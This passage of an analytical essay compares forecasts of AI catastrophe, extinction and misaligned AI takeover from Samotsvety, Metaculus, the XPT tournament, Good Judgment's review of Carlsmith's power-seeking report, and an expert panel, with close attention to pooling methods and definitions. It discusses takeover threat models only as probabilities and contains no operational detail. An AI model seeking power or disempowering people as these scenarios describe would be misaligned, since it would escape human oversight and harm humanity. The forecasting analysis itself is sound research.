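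The 25% and 10% estimates were for different questions, so the drop doesn't mean that the team had become less worried. The 2022 question covered 78 years, and the 2024 question covered ten. The 2024 threshold of a million deaths is about 0.012% of humanity, roughly 800 times lower than the XPT's threshold for an AI catastrophe. A bloodless takeover would count only in 2022, and a terrorist attack planned with AI would count only in 2024. Of the seven forecasters who took part in 2024, only Lifland, Sempere, Jonathan Mann and Tolga Bilge had answered the 2022 survey.

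Six of the seven forecasters gave a figure for AI, and this time the team published all of them: 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The published aggregate of 9.7% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability. Other ways of combining the figures give different results. The six odds are 0.111, 0.010, 0.667, 0.190, 0.020 and 0.538. Their product is about 0.00000157, the sixth root of that is 0.108, and 0.108/1.108 gives 9.7%.

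| Way of pooling the six forecasts | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, after dropping 1% and 40% | 11.0% |
| Median (halfway between 10% and 16%) | 13% |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% |

The team didn't drop the extremes this time, so its 2022 and 2024 methods differ slightly. The page also mislabels the calculation as a "geometric mean of forecaster probabilities". A geometric mean of the probabilities would have been 8.7%.

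Comments beneath the forecasts give some of the reasoning that was missing in 2022, and arithmetic links two of them to particular answers. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it didn't. This was presumably the person who said 40%, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. Another admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20% and joked about polling themselves and taking a geometric average. The geometric mean of those odds corresponds to 2.2%, which suggests that this person gave the 2% answer, even though their estimate was sometimes as high as 20%.

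The comments also suggest that the forecasters answered different questions. The forecaster who gave 40% counted wars fought with AI, along with misuse and takeover. A commenter who expected superintelligence to be a large cause of war wasn't sure whether to count such wars under AI. The team's rule was to count an event under every heading it fits, so an AI-designed pathogen released during a world war would count three times. This overlap means the probabilities for different disasters shouldn't be added together, and it probably explains some of the difference between 1% and 40%.

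This appears to be the team's latest forecast of AI risk, since the blog on Samotsvety's website has sections for 2021 to 2024 and nothing later. Other forecasters have published newer figures. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) quotes expert forecasts of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

### Choosing between 10% and 17%

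The geometric mean of odds is popular among forecasters, but it has critics. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post that argues for the ordinary average, starts with an example in which exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event ought to be one-third. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% to each, so the three add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

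The post also objects that a single unreliable forecaster can move the log-odds average as far as they like. In Samotsvety's 2024 numbers, for example, if the person who said 1% had said 0.1%, the pooled forecast would have fallen from 9.7% to 6.8%, while the ordinary average would have fallen only from 17.3% to 17.2%. Weighing costs against benefits also requires probabilities rather than their logarithms, because a precaution against a disaster is worth twice as much if the disaster is twice as likely.

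Several commenters disagreed. One reported that the median and the average of log odds had both done far better in practice than the ordinary average, and that Metaculus had found the same. Another wrote a simulation in which forecasters watch the same situation but stop at different times. Those who watch for longer know more and tend to hold more extreme views, so the method that gives extreme views more weight does better. A third commenter imagined nine people who put a lottery ticket's chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in ten. The ordinary average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a good buy.

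The best way to pool the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If someone at 1% has information that the others lack, it makes sense to use a method that gives low numbers extra weight. In the post's preferred model, one person in the group has the right picture but nobody can tell who, and the ordinary average is correct. Samotsvety's situation looks more like this second case. Its members talk to each other and have access to much the same public evidence, so they probably disagree more about how to picture the future than about facts. That favours the ordinary average, 17%. The evidence from past questions favours the lower numbers, but those questions had known answers, and nobody can run the same test on forecasts of AI disaster. It seems best to quote both ends, "10% to 17%, depending on how you pool", and to distrust any argument that works only with one of them.

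The averaging method makes little difference when forecasters roughly agree. In the January 2023 timelines, where the answers for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, the ordinary average and the geometric mean of odds never differed by more than about one percentage point.

### Is there a team view?

Samotsvety's members disagreed widely about the chance of AI takeover, though the group is often said to put it at 25%. At least one member thought takeover was very unlikely, and at least one thought it was close to certain. The highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of about 350 in odds, and by a factor of nearly 1,200 for existential catastrophe given AGI. Members had read the same report and discussed it for weeks, so a lack of discussion can't explain the disagreement.

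The team's track record therefore gives only limited support to the 25% estimate. A good record might be a reason to trust a forecaster's probability, but here it would be a reason to trust both 3% and 91.5%, which can't both be close to the truth. The record can support only the pooled figure, on the assumption that individual errors partly cancel. Errors cancel best when many forecasters make them independently, but Samotsvety had eleven forecasters who had studied together.

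With so few forecasters, the result also depends on who takes part. In 2024, leaving out the person who said 1% would have raised the pooled forecast to almost 15%, and leaving out the person who said 40% would have lowered it to 7%. Samotsvety (2022) warned in an October 2022 update to its nuclear forecasts that, with so few estimates, the results were "fairly sensitive" to each one. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and the pooled forecast for takeover falls to 14% if it includes only the five members who weren't highly engaged in the movement before joining the team.

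The team agreed more about when AGI would arrive than about the danger from AI. In January 2023, all eight forecasters gave AGI a 20% to 40% chance of arriving by 2030. On danger, eleven Samotsvety members gave answers from 3% to 91.5%, and their pooled forecast was 25%.

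## Reading Metaculus forecasts of AI catastrophe

People usually get an AI risk figure from Metaculus by multiplying the answers to three questions in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, which Tamay Besiroglu (2018) started. The product was about 7.5% in October 2024 and 2.6% in June 2026. Other questions on the platform imply figures from under 1% to over 20%, so a Metaculus forecast of AI risk means little without its date and the questions used to calculate it.

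### Multiplying the three questions

1. Will the human population fall by at least 10% in any period of five years before 2100? In October 2025, 413 forecasters put this at 35% on the question page, Tamay's (2018) *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*.
2. If such a catastrophe happens, will an AI failure be the cause? In June 2026 the forecast on Metaculus was 25%, from 468 forecasters.
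3. If AI does cause a catastrophe, will it reduce the population by 95% or more? In June 2026, 329 forecasters on Metaculus put this at 30%.

Multiplying the first two probabilities gives 0.35 × 0.25, or about 8.8%, for an AI catastrophe. Multiplying by the third gives 2.6% for what the series calls near-extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) defines near-extinction as a loss of at least 10% of the population within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. Around 400 million people could survive that, whereas the XPT's definition of AI extinction allows fewer than 5,000 survivors.

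The second question covers any catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post that compares forecasts on Metaculus and the betting site Manifold. Some forecasters may therefore be counting wars fought with AI weapons, even though the question's term "artificial intelligence failure-mode" suggests misaligned AI.

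The product has fallen a long way in under two years:

| Date | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause | It kills 95% | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| October 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% | 2.8% |
| June 2026 | 35% (from October 2025) | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

The first row comes from an October 2024 copy of the third question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, and the second from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*.

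Most of the fall comes from the third question. Its forecast dropped from 68% to 22% by August 2025, as Tamay's page for the first question showed at the time, and was back at 30% by October. It's hard to think of any AI news in those months that would justify such large moves in both directions. Between October 2024 and June 2026, about a hundred people joined the 226 already forecasting on the question, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. In early 2025 a quarter of the forecasters were already at 15% or lower. So newcomers with low estimates could have caused much of the drop even if nobody changed their mind.

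AI also differs most from other dangers on the third question. In September 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a biological catastrophe only a 7% chance of killing 95% of people, and in late 2025 they gave a climate disaster a 1% chance of doing so.

### What the multiplication hides

Each of the three percentages is a median, so multiplying them has the same drawback as multiplying Samotsvety's pooled forecasts and can produce a large error. Suppose three forecasters answer all three questions, and each gives 5% to a different question and 50% to the other two. Each then thinks the chance of near-extinction is 1.25% (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5). But the median answer to every question is 50%, so multiplying the medians gives 12.5%, ten times what any of them believes.

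On Metaculus the problem is worse, because different people answer each question. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible may skip the question about how many people it would kill. The product of the three medians may not match any forecaster's view.

The forecasters also disagreed very widely, which the medians don't show. In early 2025 the middle half of forecasts ranged from 14% to 52% on the first question, from 15% to 75% on the second and from 15% to 87.5% on the third. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives a 0.3% chance of near-extinction, and multiplying the high ends gives 34%.

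The current figure also depends on a question that isn't specifically about AI, which is how likely any global catastrophe is. The latest calculation uses 35%, but Tamay's essay *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, which used forecasts weighted by track record, gave 18%. Using 18% and leaving the other two answers unchanged would lower the probability of near-extinction from AI to about 1.4%, roughly half the current figure.

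### The community prediction and the weighted prediction

Metaculus has combined its users' forecasts in two ways. Each question page shows the community prediction, which Metaculus describes as a median weighted by recency. It does not weight forecasters by accuracy, so a newcomer counts as much as someone with hundreds of good forecasts. The "Metaculus prediction" gave more weight to people with better records and corrected for their past miscalibration. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, though old values remain in its archive.

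The two methods have produced very different probabilities of a 95% population loss from all causes. The community predictions once implied 12.16% and the weighted predictions 3.66%. The weighted near-extinction estimates for September 2023 add up to exactly 3.66%, so the 12.16% figure probably dates from around then or a little later. AI accounts for 3.39 of the 3.66 percentage points.

The weighted estimates for AI roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. According to Tamay, the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, and the chance of near-extinction from 1.56% to 3.39%. Between those dates, Hadshar quoted 3.99% for catastrophe and 1.9% for near-extinction. But June 2022 may have been a low point. Tamay's essay, which drew on three years of forecasts and so probably dates from late 2021 or soon after, put near-extinction from AI at 2.6%.

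Metaculus's better forecasters may worry less about AI, but the weighted prediction isn't enough to show that they do. Tamay explains that besides weighting forecasters, it "extremized" their forecasts, which means moving the combined probability further from 50% when many people with strong records agree. This lowers a forecast that is already below 50%.

As a hypothetical adjustment, raising the odds for each of the early 2025 answers to the power of 1.5 would lower 33% to 26% and 40% to 35%, and leave 50% unchanged. The product would fall from 6.6% to 4.5%, even with the same forecasters counted. Forecasters disagreed a lot on these questions, so the real adjustment may have been smaller. Still, the whole gap between 12.16% and 3.66% can't be assumed to reflect a difference between ordinary and expert opinion.

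The weighted prediction wasn't much more accurate, either. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives it a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a forum post on the platform's accuracy, puts the scores across all questions at 0.122 and 0.127, but notes that the gap can be larger in some categories, including AI. Neither comparison shows which method is better on near-extinction, since errors about rare events barely affect Brier scores.

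### Why does the question on human extinction give a lower number?

The most active Metaculus question on the subject is jzima's (2017) *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*. For a time, its forecast was 0.3% to 0.5%, while the Ragnarök series implied a 3.66% or 12.16% chance of losing 95% of humanity. By November 2025 the forecast had reached 1%, with about 1,700 forecasters.

The forecasts conflict partly in appearance only, because losing 95% of people is not extinction. Another question is whether humans would die out within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, roughly what a 95% loss would leave. The 44 people who answered gave this a 22% chance in November 2025, and the forecast on another copy of the question on Metaculus was 29%.

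Multiplying by the 22% turns the community's 12.16% for near-extinction into 2.7% for extinction, still nine times the 0.3% on the direct question. The weighted 3.66% becomes 0.8%, less than three times the 0.3%. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between near-extinction and extinction accounts for about 40% of the gap for the community prediction and 60% for the weighted one.

The conflict has since shrunk. Forty-three people on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that a global catastrophe of any kind, if one occurred, would kill 95% of humanity. Multiplying this by the 35% chance of a catastrophe gives 3.5% for near-extinction from all causes. Multiplying that by the same 22% as before gives about 0.8% for extinction, close to the 1% on the direct question.

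But the 22% looks too low for AI, because an AI might try to kill the survivors of a takeover, whereas nothing would be trying to kill the survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war. In October 2025, lbiii's (2024) *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* stood at 2%, while the Ragnarök series gave 2.8% for near-extinction from AI. Together, these imply that about 70% of near-extinctions caused by AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people.

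*Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that a population of 5,000 would probably not last, citing a review in which the median estimate of the smallest viable population, across many species, was 4,169. If so, Metaculus gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that would nearly always lead to human extinction and, at about the same time, a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause. The outcomes are so similar that different definitions can't explain much of this discrepancy, though rounding might.

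The forecasts conflict even more when the question mentions AGI. In autumn 2025, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022) showed a risk of 50% if AGI arrived in 2025–2029, 28% if it arrived in the 2030s, 16% in the 2040s or 2050s, and 15% later in the century. In June 2026, Metaculus' median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was February 2033, with a one-in-four chance of it arriving before late March 2029 and a three-in-four chance by June 2041.

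A cautious calculation combines the two:

- a quarter of the probability comes before late March 2029, at 50% risk, which adds 12.5 percentage points
- another quarter comes between then and February 2033, at 28% or more, which adds at least 7
- another comes between February 2033 and June 2041, at 16% or more, which adds at least 4.

The total is at least 23.5%, even ignoring any AGI that arrives after June 2041. "Existential risk" may include futures in which most people survive, which could explain some of the difference from 2.6% but is unlikely to explain a factor of nine. A reader could cite this question to claim that Metaculus agrees with Samotsvety's 25%, or jzima's to claim that it agrees with the sceptics.

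### Different people, or not much thought?

About 1,700 people answered the question about human extinction in general, but only 76 answered the one about AI reducing the population below 5,000. Tamay warns that the people who worry most about global catastrophes may also be the most likely to forecast them and to keep updating their forecasts. Giving more weight to recent forecasts would then give these people extra influence.

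Those who do answer fall into two groups. When lbiii's question had 44 forecasters, the median on Metaculus was 1.0% but the mean was 19.1%. If half of the answers were at or below 1%, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. Answers to will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* split in the same way. In October 2024, its 70 forecasters had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%, so the upper half averaged at least 25%.

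When forecasters split into two camps, the median falls within the larger camp, even if that camp is only slightly larger. A few new forecasters can then move the median a lot, although medians usually resist a few unusual answers. The forecast on Will_aldred's question rose from 1% in October 2024 to 7% in early 2025, then fell to 2% by October 2025. Quoting "1%" for a group like this omits the large minority who think the risk is dozens of times higher.

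Similarly, two Manifold questions asked whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, and one stood at 13% and the other at 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is very likely, created the 13% question. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that people sympathetic to his views were more likely to find that question, though the two questions also paid out differently.

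Some of the inconsistency is probably carelessness. In June 2026, the question on whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people had 329 forecasters and 22 comments. The matching question on biological catastrophes had 166 forecasters and two comments in September 2026. People can think hard without commenting, but there is little sign that many worked through these questions, and they have little to gain from it because a correct forecast of extinction would never be scored. On Manifold, thinly traded questions briefly gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000. These can't both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

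The medians alone don't show how much of the remaining conflict comes from different people answering different questions and how much comes from careless answers. Telling these apart requires the individual forecasts of people who answered several of the questions. If the same person gives 2% for extinction by AI and 1% for extinction by any cause, the answers are careless. If each person's answers are consistent, the conflict comes from differences in who answered each question. The two camps in lbiii's and will_aldred's questions suggest that such differences are the bigger cause there. For the Ragnarök series, I don't strongly favor either explanation.

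### Whether Metaculus counts as a group of skilled forecasters

The community prediction shouldn't go on a list of skilled forecasters with high estimates because anyone can take part, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. A crowd can be accurate even when its members are not, and the community's Brier scores on ordinary questions are good. But the few dozen people who answer a question about AI and extinction are not the same crowds that earned those scores.

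Metaculus hires Pro Forecasters, mostly from among the users with the best records. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and some 80 outside sources, places them ahead of AI systems, which have nearly caught up with the community prediction. Forecasts from the Pros on the Ragnarök questions would be much better evidence than the community median.

The weighted prediction is the closest thing in the series to a skilled forecast. Its September 2023 value of 3.39% for near-extinction from AI counts against the idea that forecasters with good records all see a negligible risk. It implies a probability of extinction between 0.7% and 2.4%, depending on whether 22% or 70% of near-extinctions end in extinction. That is a moderately high estimate, though far below Samotsvety's for takeover, and it is now three years old. Lifland, who has inside experience of both groups,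 gives Metaculus little weight on this subject.

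## Comparing the estimates with the 2022 tournament

Samotsvety published its takeover estimate in September 2022, and the XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. The two groups therefore had almost the same news available, so the gap between 25% and 0.38% must come from the questions they answered or from how they interpreted the evidence.

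### How the tournament worked

Participants debated 59 questions over about four months. They first forecast alone, then joined separate online teams of superforecasters and specialists, and finally the organisers brought the two groups together to argue. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which it treats as the "gold standard" for estimates of future biological catastrophes.

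Sources disagree about the size of the two sides. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk. A 2025 post by the Forecasting Research Institute has the numbers the other way round, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. These are the medians for AI:

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
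| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI was more likely than extinction from nuclear weapons (0.38% against 0.074%). Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median suggests that they gave an AI catastrophe roughly an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and a nuclear one about 2%. They didn't treat 0.38% as negligible, since both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters.

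Few participants changed their minds over four months of debate. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers to one question about AGI fell by 42%, while that of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled, though only five experts answered. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would not soon be embarrassed by a poor score.

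The tournament's format may partly explain why participants failed to converge. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. The failure to converge is therefore only weak evidence that participants would still disagree after better discussion.

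The medians also don't show how widely the superforecasters disagreed about AI, a disagreement also found among Samotsvety's members. In the first stage, superforecasters' forecasts for AI extinction by 2030 ranged from 0% to 21.9%. Because only about 88 people answered, the highest forecast alone would raise the mean to 0.25% or more, some 2,500 times the final median.

The decimal places in 0.38% don't deserve much trust either. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and changed the examples. In a comment on the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it.

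### The ratio depends on the pairing

The table puts the tournament's figures for 2100 beside those from Samotsvety and Metaculus.

| Forecasters and date | Outcome | Condition | Method | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | None | Median | 0.38% |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | None | Median | 2.13% |
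| XPT AI experts, October 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | None | Median | 3% |
| XPT AI experts, October 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | None | Median | 12% |
| Metaculus, 2022–23 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | None | Product of two forecasts | 3.99% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI extinction by 2100 | None | Median, weighted by recency | 2% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | None | Product of two medians | 8.8% |
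| Metaculus, June 2026 | Near-extinction from AI by 2100 | None | Product of three medians | 2.6% |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | No earlier catastrophe | Geometric mean of odds, extremes dropped | 25% |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI, any date | AGI by 2070 | Geometric mean of odds, extremes dropped | 38% |

Samotsvety's 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, 12 times their 2.13%, and about twice the AI experts' 12%, but none of these ratios compares estimates of the same outcome. The hundredfold ratio between the 38% and the 0.38% has the same problem, and it also ignores the condition on the 38%. Metaculus and the XPT do share a definition of extinction, and their estimates differ about fivefold (2% against 0.38%), with three years between the forecasts.

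Extinction is probably the worst match for takeover. According to Hadshar, XPT teams that doubted extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching millions of people in remote places. Those are good reasons to expect survivors, but not to expect that humans would stay in charge. Other arguments from the same teams also count against takeover, for example that people would refuse to hand critical systems to AI, or that regulation would work.

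The catastrophe question is a closer match for takeover, but still a loose one. The 2.13% estimate includes terrorists or governments using AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and it excludes any takeover that kills few people. Superforecasters could therefore consistently have put the probability of takeover above or below 2.13%, and the organisers didn't ask them to estimate it.

The later study of 22 people who disagreed about AI shows how far the wording alone can move such a ratio, because both camps answered identical questions. These figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*:

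| Outcome | Concerned experts | Sceptics, mainly superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, narrowly defined | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| A broader set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The narrow definition covered extinction and a collapse of the population or economy from which humanity never recovers. The two camps seem irreconcilable under this definition, but they nearly agree on the thousand-year question. They disagreed largely about how soon and how completely things would go wrong.

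### Timelines and danger

A forecaster can assign a low probability to AI catastrophe because they think advanced AI is far away, or because they think it will arrive and do no lasting harm. The organisers surveyed participants after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, and the 78 superforecasters who replied gave separate answers on each point.

The survey's definition of AGI, which Hadshar gives in full, is almost the same as the one the FTX Foundation had given Samotsvety, so the answers can be compared. The main difference is that the foundation's definition also included any AI that causes human extinction.

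The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Linear interpolation between those two estimates gives about 52% by 2070.

The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Without that condition, the same 78 people had given 0.225% in the tournament, so assuming AGI more than quadrupled their estimate. Extending the deadline to 2200 raised the 1% to 3%. Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe has no deadline, so it is better compared with the 3%.

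Swapping the two groups' answers gives a rough idea of which belief accounts for more of the difference between their estimates. Each cell is a probability of AGI by 2070 multiplied by a probability of disaster if AGI arrives.

| | XPT superforecasters' danger (3%) | Samotsvety's danger (38%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XPT superforecasters' timelines (13%) | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Samotsvety's timelines (about 52%) | 1.6% | 20% |

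Adopting Samotsvety's timelines multiplies the risk by four, and adopting its view of the danger multiplies it by nearly 13. On a logarithmic scale, timelines account for about a third of the distance between the corners and danger for two-thirds. These shares are rough because pooled forecasts don't multiply exactly, but danger has the larger share at any plausible 2070 figure for Samotsvety. If that figure is 32% instead of 52%, timelines account for about a quarter of the distance, and if it is 73%, two-fifths.

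The tournament's AI experts fit the same pattern. They gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2070, not much higher than the superforecasters' 13%. But they gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI came by then, six times the superforecasters' figure.

This also limits how much faster AI progress should raise the risk estimate of anyone who trusts the XPT superforecasters. If AGI by 2070 were certain, their estimate of extinction by 2100 would rise only to about 1%. An estimate of 10% or more requires a different view of what AGI would do.

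### How solid is the 13%?

The survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no teamwork, and some of the answers conflict. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, although the chance by the later date can't be lower. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

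The larger conflict is with their own tournament forecasts. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. About 30 superforecasters gave median probabilities of 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Given the 20.5% median for 2050, 13% for 2070 looks too low. The 74.8% median for 2100 is almost the same as Samotsvety's 73%, which would leave no disagreement about whether AGI arrives this century.

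The forecasters still disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In another XPT question, they estimated the date of the first AI system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. Samotsvety's members, using a similar test in January 2023, gave 2041 as their average estimate of the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving.

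The superforecasters expected advanced AI later, by perhaps two decades, but the fourfold difference in the estimated chance of AGI by 2070 may well be an artefact of one hurried survey. If it is, disagreement about how dangerous AI would be explains even more of the gap in estimates of catastrophe.

### Good Judgment's superforecasters on Carlsmith's report

The closest to a like-for-like comparison comes from Good Judgment Inc, which asked 21 superforecasters to review the Carlsmith report that Samotsvety's members had worked through. In September 2022, the month of Samotsvety's survey, each reviewer independently assigned probabilities to the report's six steps. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other and more superforecasters could join, and collected final answers in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder where Carlsmith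 worked, paid for the project.

| Step, by 2070, assuming the earlier steps | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Much harder to build them without unintended power-seeking | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
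| This grows until it disempowers humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps gives 42% using their final answers and 21% using Carlsmith's. The superforecasters expected highly capable AI within decades and thought it would probably be hard to make safe.

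The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith about the last three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. Most of the difference comes from the fifth step, where they gave a 5% chance that AI systems already doing over a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. In effect, they expected serious accidents that people would then bring under control. Slow timelines contributed almost nothing to their low overall estimate.

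Their answer to the last step is odder. They gave only a 40% chance that permanently disempowering nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Perhaps some imagined benevolent AI rulers, or took "existential" to mean extinction. Either way, they must have thought takeover more likely than the 1% they gave for all six steps. Dividing 1% by 40% suggests about 2.5%.

Lifland recalled that almost all of Samotsvety's members put disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. The superforecasters gave 2.5% for the same outcome and deadline, and both groups had read the same material. If Samotsvety's typical answer was between 5% and 10%, it was two to four times the superforecasters' figure, or up to ten times if the superforecasters' true figure was only 1%. Lifland was recalling minimums and not reporting a survey, so the gap could be somewhat larger, but it is still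 far smaller than 66-fold.

The 2.5% is uncertain too, because the superforecasters' six final medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked for the total. Medians needn't multiply to the total, as the Metaculus forecasts showed. People can also underestimate a risk by splitting it into many steps and setting each step's probability too low because they don't fully account for the earlier steps having happened. This error is known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment asked the reviewers about it, and some may have raised their totals on purpose.

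Working alone, five of the 21 reviewers put the total probability at 5% or more, with a high of 15%, while three put it at zero or below one in ten million. The reviewer who said 15% had given step probabilities that multiply to 0.4%. Expertise didn't separate high estimates from low ones, since the five included three of the ten reviewers whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts and two of the eleven non-experts. The claim that all superforecasters think the risk is tiny is therefore false for existential catastrophe as well as for takeover.

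Carlsmith read the reviews and moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers, because the written arguments were mostly unpersuasive.

### What remains on matching outcomes

Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about AGI directly. In May 2023 they gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI existed by 2070, they saw a 6% chance that loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200.

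| | Good Judgment superforecasters, May 2023 | Samotsvety, September 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI within about 20 years | 12% | 32% |
| AGI by 2070 | 40% | about 52% (interpolated) |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 73% |
| Existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 6% (loss of control, by 2200) | 38% (any AI cause, any date) |
| Product of the second and fourth rows | 2.4% | 20% |

When the outcomes are roughly matched, Samotsvety's estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. Nearly all of that difference comes from how dangerous each group thinks transformative AI would be, where the ratio is about six. Part of that ratio reflects different definitions, because Samotsvety's members also counted catastrophes that don't involve a loss of control. The ratio falls to five when the superforecasters' 6% is compared with Samotsvety's rough 31% for takeover given transformative AI.

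The dates of the forecasts have the opposite effect. Good Judgment collected its final answers after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Samotsvety had shortened its timelines by January 2023. Samotsvety's forecasts from that month imply about a 70% chance of AGI by 2070, though they use a different definition. Using them would raise the overall ratio from eight to eleven.

Even after accounting for different definitions, the estimates still seem to differ by a factor of five to ten. This difference matters because a 2% risk and a 20% risk call for different policies. But a 2% chance of losing humanity's future is not reassuring, and people who quote 0.38% as the superforecasters' verdict seldom mention the 2% figure.

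The two sets of superforecasters also disagree. Those in the XPT survey gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and Good Judgment's gave it 40% a few months later. News from AI laboratories may explain part of the difference, and question wording and the months of group discussion may explain the rest. The gap is a reason not to treat any single number as the view of superforecasters in general.

### The expert panel of 2026

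All these figures are more than three years old. The most useful newer ones come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer a new set of questions roughly every month.

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and its catastrophe question used the same threshold as the XPT's. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians, shown here with the XPT's.

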